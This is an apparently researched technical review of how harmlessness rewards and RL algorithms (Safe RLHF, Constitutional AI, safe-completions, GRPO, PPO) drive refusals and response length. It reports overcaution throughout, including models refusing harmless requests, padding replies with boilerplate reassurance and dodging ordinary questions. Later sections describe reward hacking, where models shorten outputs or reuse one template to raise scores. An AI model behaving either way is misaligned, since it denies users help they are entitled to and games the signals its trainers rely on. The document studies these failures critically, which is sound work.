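The refusal scores highest for any ν above 4. The overview is already harmless, but a high fixed weight still rewards the model for being safer than necessary. If harm scores below zero didn't count towards the penalty, the overview would score higher than the refusal at every ν.

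A reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons produces a single score, with no explicit weight for either goal. A refusal's score therefore depends on the raters' choices. If raters preferred refusals to every other reply to risky requests, refusing scores highest on such requests, no matter how useful a harmless overview would have been.

Another option is to set a limit on harm. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, train a reward model R for helpfulness and a separate cost model C for harm. They then maximise

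E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where d sets how strict the limit is. With d = 0, the best policy in the car example gives the step-by-step reply a third of the time and the overview the rest of the time, for an average cost of exactly zero. It never refuses. If the overview were not available, the best policy would refuse half the time and give the harmful reply the other half, because each refusal offsets one harmful reply. Dai and colleagues would have preferred a limit on every single reply, but they found that hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. Under that stricter limit, the model would always give the overview, and would refuse only if nothing more helpful was harmless.

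A developer can also use rules that classify each request as one to answer or one to refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's earlier safety training this way in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. If the right decision earns 1 point and the wrong one 0, a model should refuse when it estimates the probability that a request is forbidden at above 50%. If answering a forbidden request loses 4 points instead of earning 0, that threshold falls to 17%. A general overview is neither full compliance nor a refusal, so the model has no reason to learn to write one.

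All these objectives are risk-neutral, and each can favour refusals under some conditions. Variance aversion would favour refusals more strongly, as it does other stock replies.

### How an assistant learned to be evasive

The best-documented case of an overcautious assistant comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to fine-tune an assistant on two sets of comparisons. For the helpfulness set, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the better of two replies. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply.

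Early in the project, many of the models gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy or professional help if a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A reply such as "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and to use it a model only has to learn to recognise harmful requests, which is easier than learning to be helpful. The trained model's scores fit this explanation, since they were in the upper tail of the comparison data on harmful prompts but well within the usual range on ordinary requests.

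The way crowdworkers labelled harmlessness probably contributed to refusals. Because they picked the worse reply at each step, conversations tended to deteriorate, and the data contained few excellent replies to harmful requests. Such a reply might explain what is wrong with the request and try to change the user's mind, an approach Bai, Jones and colleagues compare to hostage negotiation. The reward model learned what to penalise, and the language model could avoid those penalties by refusing.

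The helpfulness and harmlessness data also conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did significantly worse than chance at predicting harmlessness choices, and vice versa. Reward models trained on a mixture did well on both, and larger ones were less sensitive to the proportions. The researchers partly solved the problem during reinforcement learning by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

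The assistant was therefore too cautious even though its objective was risk-neutral. The paper suggests reshaping the scores to discourage bad behaviour more than they reward good behaviour, which would be an asymmetric penalty, but only as future research.

Caution also took different forms in the published replies. When a user asked who the most beautiful person was, the model declined in two sentences. Asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, it disclaimed any personal opinion, which lengthened the reply, but still described US law and public opinion and answered yes.

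### Rewarding refusals that explain

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, traced the evasiveness to crowdworkers who had rewarded it. They wanted an assistant that would still decline harmful requests but always explain why.

Their method uses 16 written principles about harm. A model writes a reply to a harmful prompt, criticises it according to one of the principles, and revises it. The researchers fine-tune a model on the revised replies. They then have an AI model compare pairs of replies according to the principles, and train a reward model on these comparisons and on human comparisons for helpfulness.

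The resulting assistants were "virtually never evasive", according to the paper, and crowdworkers judged them less harmful than assistants trained on human harmlessness labels. But the researchers had also changed the instructions, telling crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. Under these instructions, the older kind of assistant received lower harmlessness ratings late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. Part of the measured improvement therefore comes from a new definition of a good reply. That definition matters for training because a bare refusal is no longer the best reply when raters prefer an explanation.

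Under the new method, each round of revision raised the replies' harmlessness scores but lowered their helpfulness scores. When the researchers trained the assistant for too long, it became overly harsh or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. In one published example, a user asks whether white people are superior to other races. The reply firmly rejects the idea, then assures the user of their own worth, which makes the reply longer but not deeper.

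One remedy was to make the AI's preferences less extreme. When the comparison model reasoned before choosing, it gave its choice a probability near 100%, and the assistants trained on these labels gave more extreme replies. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 99% preference implies a reward difference of 4.6, while a 60% preference implies a difference of 0.4. With the limit, a slightly safer but more exaggerated reply raises the policy's reward much less. This is the opposite of a heavy penalty for harm, and it improved the results.

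Other developers have changed the ratings directly. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends Safe RLHF to models that also process images, tells annotators to give a simple refusal 0 for harmlessness unless it offers a useful next step. A brief explanation can earn 1 point if it guides the user towards something safer, and scores of 2 or 3 require a thorough explanation. A reward model that learns this scale will usually score long replies as the safest. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives, so harmlessness training may now lengthen many of the replies that it once shortened.

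### Limiting average harm in practice

Dai and colleagues tested their limit on average harm with Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. Crowdworkers checked each reply for 14 categories of harm, labelled it safe or unsafe, and ranked replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Training maximised helpfulness minus λ times harm. The algorithm raised λ when average harm was above the limit and lowered it when average harm was below, so the reward for extra caution shrank once the model met the limit.

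After three rounds, the share of harmful replies on the test prompts had fallen from 53.1% to 2.5%. Human judges also rated the model above the original by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

The researchers also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 5 and above improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 and below did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but did worse than the adjustable weight. So the same harm scores can produce a helpful or an overcautious assistant, depending on how the objective uses them.

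Separate labels made the data more consistent too. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

These results seem to conflict with the criticism, mentioned earlier, that Safe RLHF often produces harmless but unhelpful replies, but both may be right. Alpaca-7B was a weak starting point, so a model could improve on it and still be too cautious. The test prompts also focused on safety, so they would not show whether the model had begun to refuse ordinary requests.

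Later methods make the limit more cautious. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the trained model meets the limit, and adds a test that the model must pass with high confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of harm instead of its average. RAD is closer to a variance-averse objective, but it still allows the model to choose the most helpful reply within its limit.

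### Grading the reply instead of the request

OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025. This method grades how safe and how helpful a model's reply is, whereas earlier training rewarded the model for deciding correctly whether to answer or refuse.

Yuan and colleagues describe two stages. In the first, they fine-tune the model on examples of reasoning about a written safety policy. The examples teach it three kinds of reply: a full answer to a harmless question, general guidance that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. The second stage is reinforcement learning with the reward

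r = h · s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A reply that follows the policy has s = 1, a severe or definite violation has s = 0, and minor or borderline violations fall in between. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a useful alternative or a well-reasoned refusal.

With invented values for the question about car thieves, the rewards might be as follows:

| Reply | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward |
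|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step methods | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

A bare refusal is safe but earns almost no reward. A refusal that offers alternatives is the best reply if even an overview would violate the policy.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The old policy was to refuse any request that resembled one for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, the decision depends on whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier. The model may give a broad overview of commonly known methods of car theft, for example, but not targeted or highly actionable help. If a user states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information. The policy deliberately reduces detail on risky subjects, but it doesn't call for vague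 wording about what the model does discuss.

Multiplying the two scores keeps the penalty for harm mild, because a severe violation earns 0, which is no worse than a useless reply. Suppose a detailed reply has h = 0.9 but might turn out to be a severe violation, and the alternative is a refusal worth 0.4. A risk-neutral model should give the detailed reply whenever the chance of a violation is below 56%. A variance penalty with λ = 1 would lower this threshold to 35%, and CVaR at a risk level of 5% would lower it to 2.8%. Adding risk aversion to this reward would therefore produce more refusals, but they would include explanations and alternatives, so they would seldom be short.

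#### Safety, helpfulness and severity

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, both models resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. The other pair was o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, and GPT-5 Thinking, which differed from o3 in many ways besides its safety training. Each model gave four replies to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. An AI grader marked replies as safe or unsafe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

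In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts, where the user's intention was unclear, but changed it little on clearly benign or malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. The grading scale partly explains this large gain, because a hard refusal scores 1, general safety information scores 2, and concrete, appropriate alternatives score 3. The model could therefore score much higher on malicious prompts just by writing better refusals. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and more helpful at each level of intent.

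These helpfulness averages leave out unsafe replies, so they compare the models on different sets of replies. If one model's most detailed replies were often unsafe, leaving them out would lower its score. A human evaluation avoids this problem. For each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five reviewers compared two replies without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Replies judged safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
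|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining comparisons of helpfulness were ties. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models on safety and helpfulness combined. The share of replies they rated clearly unsafe was 33% lower for the safe-completion model in the controlled pair and 50% lower for GPT-5 Thinking than for o3.

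The remaining unsafe replies were less serious. A separate grader rated each one by the severity and likelihood of the possible harm. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies had moderate or high ratings, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe replies overall, so the share of all replies with moderate or high ratings fell by more than a factor of 2.9. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was as safe as its counterpart on these prompts and about half a point more helpful. It gave slightly more unsafe replies to malicious requests about illicit behaviour, but the researchers think these were mostly low in severity.

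OpenAI therefore reduced the most serious harms, which is the purpose of a tail measure such as CVaR, without penalising variance or making replies less helpful. The experiment does not show which change was responsible, because the controlled pair differed in both the first stage of safety training and the reward. OpenAI gives the same overall account of the results in GPT-5's system card, a safety report that accompanies the model. According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet also describes a preference for replies that are both within policy and more helpful.

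The published examples suggest that the new refusals are much longer. In OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account for general readers, a user asks for technical figures for setting off fireworks and tells the model to be concise. GPT-5 replies in about 165 words, with specific and relevant advice but none of the figures. It refers the user to fire standards, manufacturers' data and certified equipment, and offers to draft a checklist. OpenAI's o3 refused a more suspicious request for the same information in eight words.

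### How often models refuse harmless requests

Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless requests that look dangerous. The best-known test is XSTest. It pairs 250 such requests with 200 unsafe ones built on similar templates, so a model cannot do well by refusing everything or answering everything (*PsychoSafe*, 2026).

A model can learn to refuse too much without reinforcement learning. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned models to imitate example replies, with no reward or penalty. They combined 1,024 ordinary instructions with 256 harmful requests and varied only the replies to the harmful ones. The usual reply begins with a stock refusal such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then gives reasons. The table gives the share of requests that the trained models answered. The harmful requests in the table come from two separate test sets.

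| Replies to harmful requests in training | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless (XSTest) | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful | Mistral-7B: harmless (XSTest) | Mistral-7B: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and reasons | 39% | 2%, 2% | 49% | 1%, 0% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3%, 2% | 56% | 5%, 1% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2%, 6% | 75% | 4%, 6% |
| Reasons, in generic terms | 66% | 3%, 2% | 69% | 4%, 3% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80% | 4%, 5% | 83% | 6%, 8% |

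Leaving out the stock refusal made the models much more likely to answer harmless questions, but slightly less safe. Kim and Kim think the stock sentence leads a model to associate refusing with superficial features of a request, such as an alarming word. Specific reasons helped more than generic ones, perhaps because they draw attention to what makes a request harmful.

In one published example, a user asked how to blow up a balloon. The model trained on both stock refusals and reasons gave a wordy, noncommittal reply, declining to explain anything that might cause harm and then recommending caution when handling balloons. The model trained only on reasons gave the steps.

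The share of harmless requests that models answer fully varies greatly between models and training methods. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) reports that, after standard safety fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B-Instruct fully answered 56.8% of harmless XSTest requests and fully refused 40.0%. Training the model to adopt a broader role that is both helpful and safe raised full answers to 66.4% and reduced full refusals to 27.2%. The remaining replies were partial refusals, whose share rose from 3.2% to 6.4%, so some full refusals may have become partial ones. With Qwen2.5-3B, the share of full answers rose from 24.0% to 35.6%.

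On OR-Bench-Hard, another set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) found refusal rates of 1.33% for Mistral-7B and 1.86% for the safety-trained SafeMoE-XL. The difference is small, about 12 versus 17 refusals out of 913 requests. These rates are hard to compare with the XSTest results because the models, the requests and the definition of a refusal all differ.

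### What refusal rates leave out

A model can stop refusing and still give poor answers. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) measures this on 200 harmless requests that tend to provoke refusals, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 19.5% of them and gave useful answers to 68.5%, where "useful" means scoring at least 4 out of 5 for both helpfulness and correctness. It answered the other 12% inadequately. A method called ACTOR reduced refusals to 14.5% and raised useful answers to 72.5%, but 13% of the requests still got inadequate answers. The average completeness score hardly changed, rising from 3.76 to 3.84.

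Many measures would miss such answers or even count them as successes. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) sorts replies into four groups: compliant and helpful, compliant but unhelpful, partial refusal and full refusal. It treats both compliant groups as desirable. *Dialectics of Alignment* compares only a reply's opening words with typical refusals, so it counts a page of generalities as an answer and treats a reply that opens with a refusal as a refusal even if useful help follows. PsychoSafe's measure counts partial refusals as refusals, and Kim and Kim also don't count overly cautious replies as answers, so their results are a better guide to whether a model commits to an answer.

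A refusal may not come from the model itself. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on prompts about biological research, also counts a reply as a refusal when the provider's separate filter blocks it. A change in the filter could therefore raise a model's refusal rate without changing how the model writes. *RefusalBench* argues that refusal rates misrank leading models on such prompts.

None of these measures counts the words, disclaimers or specific claims in an answer. Plenty of evidence shows that harm training can make models refuse harmless requests, but hardly any shows whether it shortens the answers they still give. The indirect evidence mostly suggests that it adds cautious wording. Anthropic's early models recommended therapy at the slightest sign of displeasure, its later overtrained models added reassurance, and the checklist-trained medical model described earlier wrote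 more safety disclaimers. However, these cases come from different kinds of training, and only the last includes a count.

Average length would be misleading unless researchers separated answers from refusals. Suppose a model's answers average 300 words and its refusals 40. If its refusal rate on harmless questions rises from 5% to 40%, its average reply shrinks from 287 words to 196, even if no answer has become shorter. With long refusals like GPT-5's, the average would fall much less, although users would lose just as many answers. Researchers could run a better test with a controlled pair of models like OpenAI's, taking harmless questions that both models answer and comparing the length, the number of disclaimers and the number of specific claims.

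## How the training algorithm turns a penalty into longer or shorter text

The training algorithm determines how an answer's score under the reward changes the probability of each token. Two algorithms can therefore turn the same penalty into text of very different lengths, even if neither is risk-averse.

Most of the evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers usually count all the tokens in a response, and most of these are reasoning that a chatbot would hide from its user. A drop in the total is therefore not evidence that the visible answer got shorter. If a model writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token answer, and training then cuts the reasoning by 70% and doubles the answer, the total still falls by 62%.

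### How GRPO cancels the size of a penalty

As a formula, the advantage that GRPO gives response i within its group is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r_i is its reward and std is the standard deviation.

Suppose that six of eight responses are good and earn 1 point, while two are bad and lose c points. The good responses have an advantage of 0.58 and the bad ones −1.73, whether c is 1 or 10. A heavier penalty widens the gap between the two rewards, but it increases the standard deviation by the same factor. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) derive the general formula in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*. If k of N responses are right and the rest are wrong, the advantages are √((N − k)/k) and −√(k/(N − k)), which depend only on the share of right responses.

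With two outcomes, any change to the rewards cancels in this way if the good reward stays above the bad one. Exponential utility and a moderate variance penalty computed separately for each prompt both meet this condition, so adding either to a right-or-wrong reward leaves GRPO's updates exactly the same.

A third outcome changes this. In another illustration, five responses are good, one abstains and earns 0, and two are bad.

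| Cost of a bad response | Advantage of a good response | Advantage of abstaining | Advantage of a bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | −0.44 | −1.60 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.40 | −1.73 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.56 | −1.73 |

Training makes abstention less likely when the penalty for a bad response is 1 point and more likely when it is 10. The effect reverses at 2.5, which is also the break-even penalty for a model that gets five of every seven answers right, so GRPO changes abstention in the right direction. But at a penalty of 100, a good answer has almost the same advantage as an abstention, although their rewards differ by one point. With such a heavy penalty, the model hardly learns to prefer a detailed, correct answer to "I don't know" as long as some responses in the group are bad.

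### Why long wrong responses lose less

GRPO's usual loss also averages over the tokens in each response, so each token's weight is the response's advantage, A_i, divided by its length. With an advantage of −1.73, each token of a wrong response is weighted −0.0173 if the response has 100 tokens, but only −0.00173 if it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages each token less in long wrong responses than in short ones, and reinforces each token more in short right responses than in long ones.

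*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this bias and argued that it explains part of the growth in response length that other researchers had taken as a sign of better reasoning. The paper's corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), still subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. It also divides the loss by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of by each response's length.

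Researchers compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 otherwise. With both algorithms, responses grew longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, but Dr. GRPO largely prevented this. On five sets of test problems, Dr. GRPO made wrong responses much shorter while maintaining accuracy. Both runs used the same scoring rule, so the algorithm caused the difference, though the experiment does not separate the effects of Dr. GRPO's two corrections to GRPO.

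If the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the size of the penalty matters again. In the group with six good and two bad responses, raising the penalty from 1 to 10 multiplies every advantage by 5.5. The reward then counts for more relative to any KL penalty, and the model can move further from its original style. Whether its text gets longer or shorter depends on what the reward favours.

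The length bias extends beyond GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all of them divide the loss by response length, although PPO's published formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every block of text has the same length and the division does no harm. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the idea that wrong responses drive the growth in length. It reports that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong responses than when it used only right ones.

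### Negative and positive rewards in PPO

Fatemi and colleagues argue that PPO favours longer responses when rewards are negative and shorter ones when they are positive. PPO estimates an advantage for each token by passing the final reward back through the response and multiplying it by a factor d at each step. (The paper calls this factor λ.) With the common value of 0.95, a token 100 places before the end receives only 0.6% of the final reward. Summed over all the tokens of a long response, the reward counts about 1/(1 − d) times, or 20 times, however long the response is. If the loss is an average over T tokens, it is therefore roughly proportional to

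−R / (T(1 − d)),

where R is the final reward minus the value network's last prediction. With R = −0.5, this is 0.01 for 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for 10,000, so the longer failure has the lower loss. With R = 1, it is −0.02 and −0.002, so the shorter success has the lower loss.

The theorem assumes that the only reward comes at the end, that d is below 1, that R has the same sign as the reward, and that the value network's prediction changes by at most ε from one token to the next. The last assumption is demanding because the formula has a possible error of about ε/(1 − d), which can be larger than the effect if ε exceeds |R|/T. For a 10,000-token response with R = −0.5, that threshold is only 0.00005 per token. PPO also recalculates its loss from new responses as training continues, so a lower loss for long responses does not by itself prove that training will make responses longer.

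The T in the formula comes from the same averaging that Liu, Chen and colleagues criticise. Without that averaging, the main term would be the same at every length. Fatemi and colleagues nevertheless reject their explanation of GRPO, because a longer response adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the number it is divided by. They argue instead that a negative advantage makes the token that ends a response less probable, so the model tends to continue where it previously stopped, and that a positive advantage has the opposite effect. This argument would also apply to Dr. GRPO. However, the proof holds all the earlier tokens fixed, whereas training changes their probabilities too, so the proof cannot establish the overall effect on length.

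If the argument is right, CVaR training might lengthen text for a reason unrelated to its objective. The standard CVaR gradient gives no episode a positive weight, which causes its "blindness to success". Every update would therefore discourage the model from ending its text where it did before.

In the most direct test, Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on four olympiad problems that it consistently failed to solve. Every response earned −0.5, and the responses grew longer as the loss fell. When they trained the same model on four unsolvable problems with GRPO, its outputs soon shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. A wrong answer earned 0 in this run, but the change made no difference because GRPO cancels any reward that is the same for the whole group. All the advantages were therefore zero, which left only the KL penalty. The researchers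 think the outputs shrank because short responses incur a smaller KL penalty, but this cannot be the full explanation, since a model that kept its original behaviour would incur none.

Constant failure thus lengthened responses under PPO and shortened them to almost nothing under GRPO. When the model could sometimes solve the problems, both algorithms shortened its responses as its accuracy rose. Training on eight mathematics problems with PPO reduced its average response on four benchmarks from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens. A seven-billion-parameter model's average fell from 5,249 to 3,149. Average accuracy rose slightly for both models, but only because of the science benchmark. It fell by about one to three points on each of the three mathematics benchmarks. The researchers had also chosen checkpoints partly for their short responses.

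### Explicit penalties on length

Developers who want shorter reasoning often penalise length directly. A fixed penalty per token can reward stopping early, so many methods make the penalty depend on correctness. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) describes a brevity reward that applies only to correct responses. The method in *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts shortening responses to a problem only when every sampled response is correct.

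Some developers also deliberately reward length in incorrect responses. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a method called AutoThink lowers the reward for correct responses as they get longer but raises it for incorrect ones. GRPO's length bias creates the same pattern by accident.

GRPO can magnify a tiny reward for brevity. Suppose all eight responses to a prompt are wrong, and the four shorter ones get a bonus of 0.01. After normalisation, the short responses have an advantage of 1 and the long ones −1, the same as if the short ones had been right and the long ones wrong. *EFRame* (2025) warns that training may then reward incorrect responses simply for being shorter. A small penalty for harm or vague wording would be magnified in the same way whenever all the responses get the same main reward.

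*DLER* (Liu, Dong et al., 2025) shows how much the training algorithm can affect response length when the penalty stays the same. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics problems and gave zero reward to any response longer than 4,000 tokens. Early in training, all 16 responses to a problem earned zero on nearly half of the problems, mostly because they were too long. Later, all 16 were right on about 40% of the problems. When both kinds of problem stayed in the training batches, responses settled at around 2,000 tokens, half the limit. When the researchers replaced them with problems that had mixed results, responses became shorter at first but then grew to use more of the limit.

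Liu, Dong and colleagues' full method also normalises rewards across the whole batch and relaxes a limit on updates that often blocked changes to words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which begin new lines of reasoning. Across five benchmarks, the average response fell from 7,747 to 2,405 tokens, and accuracy rose on all five. On the AIME 2024 competition, wrong responses shrank from 736 reasoning steps to 131, and right ones from 245 to 108. With the same training method, other penalty formulas only traded accuracy against length. They conclude that the choice of algorithm matters more than the form of the penalty.

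### Short or simple outputs without risk aversion

There is little evidence about text that users see, and some of it comes from short stories. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) used GRPO to make Llama-3.1-8B's stories more varied. Malformed stories, including any under 50 words, received a reward of −1. Because training tended to shorten the stories, the researchers added a penalty for shortness. They tried two exponential versions of this penalty, but the average length still fell from 481 words to 366 with one and 410 with the other. With a linear version, the average was 484 words.

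The token limit may have contributed to the shortening. The reward favoured complete stories, but the model had only 700 tokens per story, and the original model left about 27% of its stories incomplete. Writing less was an easy way to avoid running out of space, though not the only way, since the version that kept its original length completed 98.5% of its stories.

Brevity can also be a form of reward hacking. In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to answer questions about images. The model's accuracy reward rose during training, but its responses became steadily shorter and were often incomplete. The algorithm they describe divides by neither the standard deviation nor the response length, so GRPO's two biases do not explain the shorter responses.

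Gulhane and Indurthi then penalised wrong responses that were shorter than the shortest right response in the group. This stabilised the length, but the longer responses were not more accurate overall. Accuracy improved on two benchmarks and fell on three, leaving the average at 43.1%.

A penalty can even prevent outputs from becoming too simple. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained two models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. Their algorithm, GSPO, normalises rewards within each group, as GRPO does. A valid diagram received up to 1 point for syntax, readability and faithfulness to the description, while an invalid one received either −1 or 0.

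For Llama 3.1 8B, the size of this penalty made no significant difference. For Qwen 2.5 14B, removing the penalty led the model to use one simple template for every process. Its readability score rose from 0.923 to 0.964, because simple diagrams are easy to read, but its syntax score fell from 0.888 to 0.750 and its faithfulness score from 0.567 to 0.547. With the penalty, 101 of Qwen's 105 diagrams were valid, compared with 104 without it.

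Rombach and colleagues found that only 36 of Llama's 105 diagrams were valid before reinforcement learning, compared with 78 of Qwen's. These results contradict their suggestion that the penalty had no effect on Llama because the model already produced few invalid diagrams.

Normalisation may explain part of the effect on Qwen. Suppose three valid diagrams earn 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, and a fourth is invalid. The advantages of the best and worst valid diagrams differ by 0.29 if the invalid one earns 0, but by only 0.13 if it earns −1. The penalty would therefore weaken the incentive to copy diagrams that score slightly better, such as a simple template. This does not explain why Llama behaved differently. Chance may also have played a part, since each setting had only one run, and two Llama runs with mathematically identical rewards had syntax scores of 0.869 and 0.926.

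### What a study of risk aversion must hold fixed

Researchers could attribute a change in length to risk aversion only if the training runs differed solely in the risk measure. The runs would need the same starting model, prompts, KL penalty, token limit, amount of training and rewards, including those for abstaining and for length. They would also need to normalise rewards, average over tokens and handle tied groups in the same way, because each of these choices can affect length on its own.

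A risk measure can still change length indirectly by making more training weights negative. Researchers could test for this with a risk-neutral run that subtracts a higher baseline from every reward. In a basic policy gradient, this makes more weights negative but leaves the average update unchanged. If responses in this run lengthened or shortened as much as in the risk-averse run, the change would probably come from the algorithm rather than risk aversion.

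Fatemi and colleagues report that on the MATH500 benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's correct responses averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519. Part of this gap exists because harder problems take longer. A method that only made the model more accurate could therefore shorten its average response, so researchers should compare lengths on questions that both models answer correctly. They should also count the visible answer separately from the reasoning and repeat each run several times.

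Chaudhary and colleagues come closest to studying how variance-averse training affects answer length. They report token counts for RA-RLHF, a risk-averse method, and for ordinary RLHF, but the completions were very short and the risk-averse run also trained more on hard prompts.
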